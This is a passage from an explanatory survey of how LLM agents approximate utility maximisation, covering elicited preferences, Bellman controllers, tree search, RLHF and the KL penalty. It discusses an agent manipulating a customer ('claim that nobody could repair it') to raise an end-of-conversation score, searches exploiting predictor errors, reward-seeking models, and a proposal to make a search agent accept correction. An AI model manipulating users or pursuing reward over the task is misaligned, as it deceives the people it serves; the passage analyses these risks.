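| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
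| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

None of the six models passed. For hotels, the average misfit ranged from $104 to $247. Qwen had the fewest disagreements but the largest misfit for hotels, probably because its answers vary more from call to call, which makes a real disagreement harder to establish. The path test gave more mixed results. Its two estimates disagreed in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in at most 4.2%.

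For flights and apartments, a designer might accept errors of 2% to 6%. The models' preferences between two offers also usually stayed the same when the question changed. But a wrapper that calculates expected utility needs the distances between the offers' utilities, and these depended on how the researchers asked. A wrapper that asks only item questions can't detect this problem, because it gets one number for each item and so always has a utility function, even though pair questions might have led to a different one.

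The study did not determine which kind of question comes closer to what a user wants, and it did not test rankings like DeLLMa's. People also give different answers when a question about what they would pay is rephrased, and the study had no human participants, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they stand in for. The study does show that a designer shouldn't treat a model's dollar figures as measurements of one fixed utility function.

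### Bellman language models

A wrapper needs no elicited preferences when its operator can state the costs in advance. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, use this approach for jobs such as telephone support, where an agent faces the same few decisions again and again. A solver works out the best move for each situation once, and a program called a controller then makes those moves without consulting the language model. They call a model run in this way a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman's equation gives the lowest expected cost V(x) of finishing a task from state x:

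V(x) = the minimum over moves a of [cost(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) × V(x′)]

Here x′ is the state after the move. Minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the negative of cost.

In the worked example, a customer can't send picture messages, and up to three things may be wrong. The method first reduces past conversations to states, using simple rules to pick out the facts that matter for the next move, such as which checks the agent has made and whether picture messages work yet. The rules record that a customer is abroad in the same way, however the customer words it.

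The method then estimates probabilities and costs. The example has eight past cases, and the cost of a check is the number of turns the customer has to take.

| Possible fault | Cases with the fault | Probability | Turns to check | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming is off while the customer is abroad | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode is on | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
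| The phone is set to 2G only | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

Each check also fixes the fault if it finds one, and the conversation ends when no faults are left. The solver sorts the checks by probability per turn. With this order, three of the eight customers finish after one turn, one finishes after two, and four finish after four, for a total of 21 turns. The other five orders take 22 to 30. Sorting this way always gives the best order when there is exactly one fault. With several faults it is an approximation, though it gives the best order here.

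Finally, the controller runs this solution in live conversations. It reads each message, updates the state, and sends a prepared question or makes a change to the account. If the rules can't parse a customer's message, the language model replies, and the controller then takes over again. The controller also stops the model from transferring the customer to a human while checks remain, but allows the transfer after three attempts.

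Vatsa and Eiers tested the method on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The real task has 14 checks. Across 1,721 training conversations, agents wrote 18,254 different messages, but the conversations passed through only 69 decision states. On one set of 114 tasks, the controller solved 90 (79%) without a language model, while the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 by itself. On a later set of 114 tasks, an improved controller raised the number Qwen solved from 33 (29%) to 109 (96%).

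Claude Opus 5.5 was already good at the task, and the controller mainly made it cheaper to run. With the controller, the model solved 112 tasks on the later set instead of 110, and its average cost per conversation fell from $0.49 to $0.012. At that rate, a controller that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations.

However, the order of the checks hardly mattered. On the earlier set, Qwen solved 102 tasks with the solver's order, 103 with the support guide's order and 97 with a random order. In 73 of the 81 failures when Qwen ran by itself on the later set, it gave up early, handing the customer to a human when the controller would still have had an action to try. The controller helped mainly by working through the whole list, which a plain checklist program could also do. The telecom results are therefore good evidence for taking routine choices away from the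 model, but weak evidence that maximising expected utility helps.

Tests on inventory control offer better evidence, because the agent must decide how much stock to order when demand and delivery times are uncertain. A standard ordering rule scored 0.445 on the benchmark's scale. The same rule scored 0.531 when it used the controller's beliefs about demand and deliveries, and replacing the rule with the solver's choices raised the score to 0.611. Planning further ahead raised it to 0.625, while the best published method scored 0.538. Vatsa and Eiers had seen results on the whole benchmark while developing the controller, so these scores may be somewhat inflated.

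Probabilities also mattered when the agent had to decide what to do about failed software tests at Mozilla. A solver that treated the most likely explanation as certain cost $32.79 per failure, while one that planned with probabilities cost $14.16. A simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23, which was not significantly different from $14.16.

The method did little for agents fixing problems in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. Most of that work is writing code, and the state determined what to do in only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns. Qwen succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts with the controller and 14 without it, a difference that chance could explain. It also succeeded in 19 when a rule stopped it at its first passing test.

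### Belief errors and choice errors

Whether an outside calculation helps depends on where the model goes wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate two sources of error. They ask a model for the probability of an event and, in a separate prompt, for a decision that depends on it. Regret is how much worse the model's decision is, on average, than the best one.

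Let p be the true probability and p̂ the one the model states. Let L(a, p) be the expected cost of action a when the probability is p, and let best(p) be the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. If the model chooses action â, then

total regret = L(â, p) − L(best(p), p)

belief error = L(best(p̂), p) − L(best(p), p)

choice error = L(â, p) − L(best(p̂), p)

Total regret is the sum of belief error and choice error. A wrapper that passes the model's stated probability to a solver always chooses best(p̂), so it removes the choice error but not the belief error.

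Suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a hail warning. A false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed hailstorm has a loss of 7. If the true probability of hail is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without one. A model that states a probability of 0.35 but doesn't issue a warning has a choice error of 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0, which a solver would correct because a warning is also the better action at 0.35.

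A choice error can also be negative. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 but issues the warning anyway. Staying silent would be better if the probability were 0.2, so the belief error is 1.0 and the choice error is −1.0. The model made the right decision, whereas a solver using its stated probability would have wrongly stayed silent.

Sun and colleagues tested current models on tables of past cases. Each case had up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model had to judge a new case. The table below shows four of the results, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret. Small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

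| Model and setting | Features | Total regret | Belief error | Choice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, no reasoning | 3 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 3 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 5 | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |

A solver would have removed nearly 90% of Qwen's regret and about three quarters of the regret of GPT-5.5 without reasoning. It would have made no difference to GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and it would have raised Gemini's regret from 0.016 to 0.026. When told the probability, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action with reasoning and chose it 87% to 90% of the time without. So on problems with only two options, a solver adds little to a model that reasons before it answers.

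A solver can still help a model whose beliefs improve faster than its decisions. Sun and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to state more accurate probabilities. On a hail-forecasting task, its belief error fell by 0.125, but the regret of the decisions it made in a separate conversation fell by only 0.024. A solver using the stated probabilities would have reduced regret by the full 0.125.

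Vatsa and Eiers found a similar gap in a simulated coding job where they knew the true probabilities. A solver that used a language model's estimates took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as a solver that used the true probabilities. A language model that chose each move itself took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The estimates may have been unusually good because Claude wrote the simulated job and Claude models made the estimates.

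### Small worlds

A solver chooses only among the actions and states on its list. Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to cases without known probabilities, discussed this limit in 1954. The advice to look before you leap, taken to its extreme, would require people to choose a plan for their whole lives, covering every possible state of the world, which Savage thought was absurd. He applied the theory to simplified problems, which he called small worlds, and admitted he had no precise rule for choosing them.

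In the farmer's small world, "avocados in a drought" counts as a final outcome, although the farmer's income would still depend on prices, insurance and much else. The utility of that outcome is already an average over everything the table leaves out. If neither the user nor the model includes frost, better forecasts of rain won't make up for the omission.

The list may also leave out the best action. Suppose avocados in a drought have a utility of −3, so that pears have a higher expected utility than avocados, 1.75 compared with 1.5. The farmer could also plant half of each. If this avoids bankruptcy and has a utility of 2.5 with normal rain and 0.5 in a drought, its expected utility is 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.0, which is higher than for either crop alone. DeLLMa would not find this option unless the user listed it, and Liu and colleagues left such mixtures to future work.

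Vatsa and Eiers bound the harm from states that are too coarse. If the situations grouped into one state differ by at most ε in the expected cost of each move, the solution loses at most 2ε per decision. This bound covers only the moves on the list. They also tested the controller on 60 tasks, each with a type of fault missing from the training data. Qwen solved 42 of these tasks with the controller and 22 without it. The controller could handle the new faults because the support guide already listed the checks for them.

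For situations that nobody listed in advance, Vatsa and Eiers use the language model, which can come up with new moves. The model chooses its replies as it would in any other agent, without calculating expected cost. The agent therefore follows its stated utility function only in the listed situations.

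## Searching over whole conversations and plans

A wrapper can score every action on a short list, but the number of plans grows too quickly with their length for it to score them all. With three possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and a conversation allows far more than three replies per turn. A tree search simulates only some of the plans and uses the results to decide which ones to simulate next.

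### Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. The search builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is a move, and it records how often it has tried each move and the average score that followed. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides each round of the search into four phases.

1. Selection: starting from the current situation, the program follows the most promising move at each node until it reaches the edge of the tree.
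2. Expansion: it adds a new situation to the tree there.
3. Simulation: it plays on from the new situation, often with random moves, until it gets a score.
4. Back-propagation: it adds the score to the average of every move on the path back to the start.

The usual selection rule picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and N is the number of times it has visited the situation. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Lecture slides from Brown University trace the rule to the problem of playing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. Kocsis and Szepesvári's tree search treats each situation as a separate slot-machine problem.

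Suppose a support assistant can either answer a customer at once or ask a question first. Scores run from 0 to 1, and c = 1. After six simulations, the program has tried answering four times, with an average score of 0.60, and asking twice, with an average score of 0.50.

| Simulations so far | Answer: tries, average | Ask: tries, average | Selection value, answer | Selection value, ask | Next move tried |
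|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4, 0.600 | 2, 0.500 | 1.27 | 1.45 | Ask |
| 7 | 4, 0.600 | 3, 0.633 | 1.30 | 1.44 | Ask |
| 8 | 4, 0.600 | 4, 0.525 | 1.32 | 1.25 | Answer |

Asking has the lower average at first, but the program has tried it less, so it selects asking. It adds a possible follow-up to the tree, plays out the rest of the conversation and gets a score of 0.9, which raises the average for asking to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.633. The next simulation scores only 0.2, and the program goes back to answering. When it has used up its budget, it typically makes the move it has tried most often, waits for the real customer to respond, and searches again from there.

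### Christopher King's proposal

Christopher King's *Proposal*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 April 2023, describes an agent that talks with a person and aims to maximise the score the person gives it at the end of the conversation. During the search, a base model simulates the person's messages and predicts the final score.

King searches over compressed messages instead of treating each token as a move. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token openings, almost all of them nonsense. He compresses the messages with arithmetic coding, which gives likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones.

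Arithmetic coding assigns each text its own part of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the text's probability. In the example with three replies, A (probability 0.70) gets the part from 0 to 0.70, B (0.25) gets 0.70 to 0.95, and C (0.05) gets 0.95 to 1. For longer texts, the model divides the line among the possible first tokens, then divides each part among the possible second tokens, and so on. Each bit of the code halves the remaining stretch of the line, with 0 keeping the lower half and 1 the upper half. A text with probability p therefore takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 4.3 for C.

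In King's search, the agent's moves are these bits. If the first bit is 0, the result is A, because everything below 0.5 belongs to A. The table shows what remains after a run of 1s, and the average predicted score if the program picks the remaining bits at random.

| Bits so far | Replies still possible | Average predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 5.0 |
| 1 | A 40%, B 50%, C 10% | 5.9 |
| 11 | B 80%, C 20% | 6.6 |
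| 111 | B 60%, C 40% | 7.2 |
| 1111 | B 20%, C 80% | 8.4 |
| 11111 | C | 9.0 |

At each of these steps, a 1 has a better average than a 0, so the search moves towards C and reaches it after five bits, whereas it finds A after one. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance would take about 20 bits, and a short search would probably never reach it. King's agent has no rule against unlikely replies, but it finds likely ones first.

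The order of the replies on the line also matters. If C lay between A and B, the bits 10 would leave A and C, whose scores average 5.8, while 11 would leave only B, which scores 6. The search would choose B at first, and would return to 10 and find C only because of the exploration bonus.

The simulated user's messages use the same code, but the program picks their bits at random, with equal chances of 0 and 1. Random bits land in a part of the line with a probability equal to its length, so each message comes up with the probability the base model assigns to it. Unlike the opponent's moves in a Go search, which are chosen to be strong, the user's messages are not chosen to lower or raise utility. Averaging over many simulations therefore estimates expected utility.

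King also considered leaving the messages uncompressed and exploring each move in proportion to its probability, but couldn't work out how. AlphaGo's selection rule does something close to this by multiplying the exploration bonus by the probability a network assigns to the move. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules in language-model systems such as PG-TD and rStar.

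### AIXI

King describes his agent as an approximation to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far, given the actions it took. It weights each program by 2^(−length in bits), so a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits. This way of predicting is called Solomonoff induction. AIXI then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action up to some horizon and takes the first step of the best one.

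No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will finish. In King's agent, the language model replaces Solomonoff induction, and tree search replaces exact maximisation.

The comparison describes the parts fairly, but the two predict differently. AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as inputs, so an action is never evidence about who chose it. A language model may treat an action as such evidence, as in the earlier example of the hidden prize, and King's agent would make the same error.

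The language model also has to predict the score, so the agent's goal is less clear than AIXI's. King discusses inserting into the conversation a story in which powerful aliens arrive and announce that they will reward the agent for accepting correction. He expects this to fail, because the model would probably predict that the text came from the program running it, and it is unclear what a predictor does when it predicts itself. He was also unsure how the language model's properties would affect the agent's goal.

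### Scoring a message or a whole conversation

King's agent maximises a score given at the end of the conversation. He contrasts this with RLHF, which he says usually produces myopic agents, which pursue only the next reward. His agent would become myopic if the user scored every message and the search maximised only the next score.

The choice affects which messages the agent sends. Suppose a customer has a faulty laptop, and the assistant is considering three messages.

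| Message | Predicted score for the message | Predicted score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at a repair | 6 | 5 |
| Ask what the screen shows | 4 | 8 |
| Claim that nobody could repair it | 3 | 8.5 |

A myopic agent guesses at a repair. An agent with the longer horizon can predict that asking a question would lead to a better result, but in this example it sends the third message, because a customer who expects nothing gives a generous score for sympathy. With a short horizon, an agent gains nothing from manipulating later scores, but it also loses the benefit of planning. A short horizon doesn't prevent flattery, which can raise the score of a single message.

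Designers can also combine rewards for single turns with rewards for whole conversations. Li and colleagues describe a training project, UserRL, that studied both kinds. With the best combination, a mid-sized open model outperformed proprietary ones, and the result held in tests with real people.

Searching over a long horizon depends heavily on the simulated user. Li and colleagues report that agents succeeded much less often with a simulated user trained on 384,000 real conversations than with one played by GPT-4o, which had been too cooperative. A search that simulated such a cooperative user would overrate plans that need the user's patience. King's use of a base model may help, and he suggests training it further on real users' responses.

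### Objections to building it

In 2023, the commenter who called the agent very dangerous if it worked added that we were lucky systems at the time were such poor agents. One objection to the reply that the agent only navigates text was that text had been enough to produce GPT-3, and that the lessons might carry over to models that handle images or control robots. King also suggests in his post that developers could let the agent run code. He presents this as a test of the model's knowledge of the world, since a model must predict the temperature to predict the output of a program that checks it. But this further weakens the text-only defence, because an agent that can run code can do more than write text, and even a message can get a person to act.

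One commenter replied that any approach to building friendly AI is dangerous. He or she argued that the search needs so many samples that it would work best with small models, and so would help safety research more than it would advance the most capable systems. The search certainly takes a lot of computation. If one simulated conversation takes 2,000 tokens, choosing one message with 50 simulations takes 100,000. Another commenter doubted that Monte Carlo tree search was the right algorithm and preferred a traditional planning program that calls the language model for specific steps.

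A commenter also questioned how new the idea was, describing a model after RLHF as an agent that uses an "improbability budget" to steer the text towards higher reward. In the example, sending C would use 4.3 bits of the budget and sending A would use 0.5. On this view, King's search does the same thing as RLHF, but while the agent is running instead of during training. Unlike RLHF, the search leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its reward affects only the current conversation.

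### LLM-MCTS, RAP and LATS

Other researchers built search agents around the same time, mostly to solve problems rather than to study alignment. According to Deng and colleagues, LLM-MCTS (2023) prompts a language model to predict the next state and the reward. In RAP (Reasoning via Planning, 2023), the model also proposes the actions. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) adds feedback from the environment, and after a failed attempt it has the model write down what went wrong for use in later attempts.

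All of these agents search over ordinary text rather than compressed text. The language model proposes a few candidate steps, and the search chooses among them. *TreeFlex* (2026) notes that in such systems the model usually also scores the candidates, while a fixed procedure decides which to expand next.

*SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) compares scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. Step-by-step reasoning without search got 34% exactly right, RAP 60% and LATS 71%. Zhu and colleagues also point out that when a program asks one model for several different steps, the answers tend to follow the same line of thought, so the branches of the tree are nearly alike. Their system takes proposals from several models and uses a version of the selection rule above to decide which model to ask. This produced more distinct branches, and the search needed fewer expansions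 to reach correct answers.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics or coding. In those fields, published gains over taking the most likely tokens are often 10% to 40%. An agent that talks with people has no such check, so it must rely on predicting what they will think.

### Random outcomes and longer plans

RAP can fail to maximise expected utility because it samples several predictions of an action's outcome from the model and keeps only the most common one. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. RAP keeps only the successful outcome for B, so it values B at 1 and chooses it, although B earns 0.6 on average. Prompting the model to consider uncertainty did not fix this.

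Their system, PlanU, gives each action several possible next states and records the spread of returns as 50 quantiles, the values that divide the results into equal shares. By default, it still scores an action by its average return, plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations. On the stock problem, it correctly estimates B's value as 0.6, though a plain average over several outcomes would give the same answer without the quantiles. King's design also avoids the error because it draws a new user reply in each simulation.

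Deng and colleagues compared the methods on a version of Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, in which each action fails 20% of the time and leaves the blocks in place. The table shows success rates with Mistral-7B, a small open model, grouped by the minimum number of actions a puzzle requires.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 51% | 28% | 13% | 0% |
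| DeLLMa | 60% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| RAP | 89% | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| LATS | 95% | 68% | 35% | 8% |
| PlanU | 100% | 80% | 56% | 22% |

DeLLMa does well on puzzles that need two actions, but its success rate drops sharply on longer ones. The comparison puts DeLLMa at a disadvantage, because it is designed for single decisions and had to treat each puzzle as one. A plan that uses the minimum number of actions and never checks for failures would succeed at most 0.8² = 64% of the time for two actions, 41% for four, 26% for six and 17% for eight. DeLLMa comes close to the first limit but falls far short of the others. Its lack of feedback therefore explains only part of the decline, and the rest must come from choosing bad plans.

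PlanU kept its advantage with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, solving 39% of the eight-action puzzles, compared with 23% for RAP and 6% for step-by-step reasoning. Its results on more realistic tasks are weaker evidence. In an online shopping test with only ten tasks, PlanU succeeded in 50% of cases and LATS in 30%.

PlanU also relies less on the language model's predictions than its description as a planner suggests. In the published algorithm, the environment supplies the next states and rewards, and the model supplies the starting value of each action. The agent practises in the puzzle and remembers what worked. This is fine for a game that can start over, but an assistant can't restart a conversation with a customer to test different messages.

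### Results on websites and in other recent tests

Web agents have the same difficulty, since some clicks can't be undone. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes a search by Koh et al. that keeps a list of the pages it has reached, estimates the value of each, and always continues from the one with the highest estimate. Most web agents instead commit to one click at a time and drop the alternatives.

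A simulator would let the agent search without clicking. *WebWorld* (2026) trained one on more than a million recorded interactions with websites and tested it on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks. Before each click, the agent proposed a few actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and a judge model picked the best.

| World model | Judge | Search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 64.3 |
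| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, rating one at a time | One step ahead | 63.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, rating one at a time | One step ahead | 64.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | One step ahead | 65.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, comparing pairs | Monte Carlo tree search | 65.4 |
| WebWorld | GPT-5, comparing pairs | One step ahead | 67.5 |

Tree search did no better than looking one step ahead. The largest improvement came from a better judge, and an agent that used GPT-4o for both jobs did slightly worse than one that didn't search. These differences are all small, and *WebWorld* gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the score of 64.3, so even the gain of 3.2 points could be due to chance. *WebWorld* concludes that world models are more useful for producing training data than for searching during use. It also reports that its simulator tends to predict overly favourable results for whatever the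 agent does, which is a serious fault when the search selects for the most favourable predicted result.

*GATS* (2026) reports much better results from a search that doesn't call a language model at all while planning. On tasks with dead ends, it succeeded every time, compared with 92% for LATS and 64% for ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning and acting without a tree search. In a harder set of twelve scenarios, the figures were 100%, 88.9% and 23.9%. The developers ran these tests themselves and left real online services, where the agent can't see the full state, to future work. Search seems to help when the agent has a reliable model of what its actions do, and the language model is often the less reliable part of the system.

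### How close these agents come to maximising

With unlimited simulations, Monte Carlo tree search settles on the move with the highest expected score according to its predictor. In practice, it runs few simulations. Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 as typical for agents and 16 to 128 for mathematics. The simulations are also random, so two searches from the same situation can end in different choices. A designer who assumes that such an agent maximises its score can therefore predict its choices fairly well when one move is clearly best, but less well when several moves have similar scores or the best one is rare.

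Most of these agents also choose only from what the model proposes. If the program draws five replies from the base model in the running example, C is among them 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. In the other 77% of cases, the search cannot find C, however long it runs. King's design has no shortlist, so more computing time brings it closer to an exact maximiser.

The values also come from a model, often the one that proposed the actions. If the model wrongly predicts a score of 9 for C, a more thorough search makes the agent more likely to send C. A comment on the forum post *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo* contrasts this with AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, which improves by searching in a perfect simulator of the game. The commenter expects a search scored by a language model to end up exploiting the model's errors.

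In all these systems, the search procedure is code that a person can read. *TreeFlex* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to navigate its own search tree, treating each complete search as one training example. The rule for deciding what to explore is then in the model's parameters.

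## Training the model itself to maximise a reward

A search agent has to simulate conversations before every message it sends. Developers can instead train the language model until it produces high-scoring replies by itself, as they do with assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Reward models and RLHF

In the first stage of RLHF, developers train a network, called a reward model, to predict people's rankings. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a number r. It learns from people's comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier, with r in place of the utility u.

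For each comparison, the training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the model scored the two replies equally and 0.05 if it scored the preferred reply 3 points higher. The comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the penalties the same.

The people who make the comparisons often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known RLHF studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model therefore represents a mixture of several people's preferences and may not match any one person's.

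In the second stage, the developers sample replies from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the parameters to make replies with above-average scores more likely. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, work this way. In the example with three replies, the average score under the base model is 5.45. Each sample of A (score 5) slightly lowers A's probability, each sample of B (score 6) slightly raises B's, and each sample of C (score 9) raises C's a lot. However, training can reinforce only the replies that the model produces, and there is a 36% chance that C never appears in a batch of twenty samples.

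For mathematics and coding, a program that checks answers or runs software tests can replace the reward model.

### The KL penalty

If training maximised only the expected reward, the best policy would send C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a problem even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should be able to say more than one thing. In practice, text from models trained this way becomes repetitive and less fluent.

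RLHF therefore usually includes a charge for moving away from the base model. If π₀(x) is the probability of reply x under the base model and π(x) is its probability under the trained policy, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) × r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / π₀(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. For a policy that always sends C, it is ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, which equals 4.3 bits, the length of C's code in the previous section. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

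The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x) = β ln π\*(x) − β ln π₀(x) + β ln Z

If we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

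J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

With β = 1, for example, the formula multiplies A's probability of 0.70 by e⁵, B's 0.25 by e⁶ and C's 0.05 by e⁹, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table shows the policies for three values of β, along with best-of-four sampling, described below, and a maximiser.

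| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.45 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 6.28 | 0.24 |
| β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 7.82 | 1.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 8.94 | 2.87 |
| Best of four | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 6.32 | 0.46 |
| Maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.00 | 3.00 |

An observer who knows β and both sets of probabilities can also rearrange the formula to work out the differences between rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this. It treats β × ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

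### The Bayesian interpretation

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as a prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood of some evidence, and π\* as the posterior. Before training, the odds of C against A are 0.05 to 0.70, or 1 to 14. With β = 1, C's extra 4 points of reward multiply those odds by e⁴ ≈ 55, which makes them about 3.9 to 1.

The interpretation is easiest to understand when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If r(x) is the log probability that text x is inoffensive and β = 1, the trained policy is exactly the base model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. When the reward is a score out of 10, the "evidence" is only the assumption that the reply is good by the standard of the reward, not a new observation about the world.

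Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the KL term ruins a model's text, while other methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work well without maximising any reward. On this view, RLHF makes a predictor predict a different kind of text. Their argument is about the target distribution, so it doesn't settle what a network learns while being trained towards it.

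The formula is also an ideal that real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so that doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the divergence.

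### Best-of-n sampling

A designer can also get higher scores without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n replies from the model, scores each one and sends the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the program sends A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. It sends C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, and it sends B the rest of the time.

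Best-of-four has an average score of 6.32, slightly higher than with β = 2, but its KL divergence is nearly twice as large. A policy from the formula with the same divergence would average about 6.66. Best-of-four scores lower because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If C's score were 6.1 instead of 9, best-of-four would still send it 19% of the time, whereas the policy with β = 1 would send it 10% of the time, down from 66%.

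Best-of-n also has to draw many replies when the best one is rare. The program would have to draw about 80 replies for each message to send C 98% of the time, as the policy with β = 0.5 does.

### How approximate the maximisation is

The smaller β is, the more closely a fully trained policy resembles a maximiser. A difference in reward equal to β multiplies the odds between two replies by e, or about 2.7, and a difference of 3β multiplies them by about 20. The assistant sends the highest-scoring reply 25% of the time when β = 2, 66% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

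The trained policy also depends on the base model's probabilities, unlike a maximiser's choice. If the base model sent C once in a million replies, the policy trained with β = 1 would send it about once in 26,000.

Even the ideal policy is not an exact maximiser of expected reward. With β = 1, always sending C scores 9 − 3.0 = 6.0 on the training objective, while the mixture in the table scores 7.82 − 1.41 = 6.41. The trained policy gains from mixing because the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, whereas an agent that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms never gains by mixing its best option with worse ones.

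### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

The training algorithm is designed to raise the expected reward. People often confuse this with the trained model itself pursuing reward, which it may or may not do.

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a model trained on a reward need not learn to pursue that reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how strongly to reinforce the computation that produced an output. Suppose a reply asks the user a clarifying question. The computation behind it might amount to asking questions when the request is unclear, pleasing the user, or getting a high score. All three produce the same reply and get the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which one the model learns.

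*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward over the pizza. It doesn't need to represent reward explicitly. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods, so it doesn't apply to a wrapper that predicts the total reward of each action and picks the highest, since that program is built to pursue predicted reward. One reply is that capable agents will plan ahead in a similar way, so the essay's argument doesn't cover the agents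 that matter most.

Another objection is that a language model has read about reward and reinforcement learning before this stage of training begins. Turner had argued that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent knows nothing about it early in training. He has since accepted the objection and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

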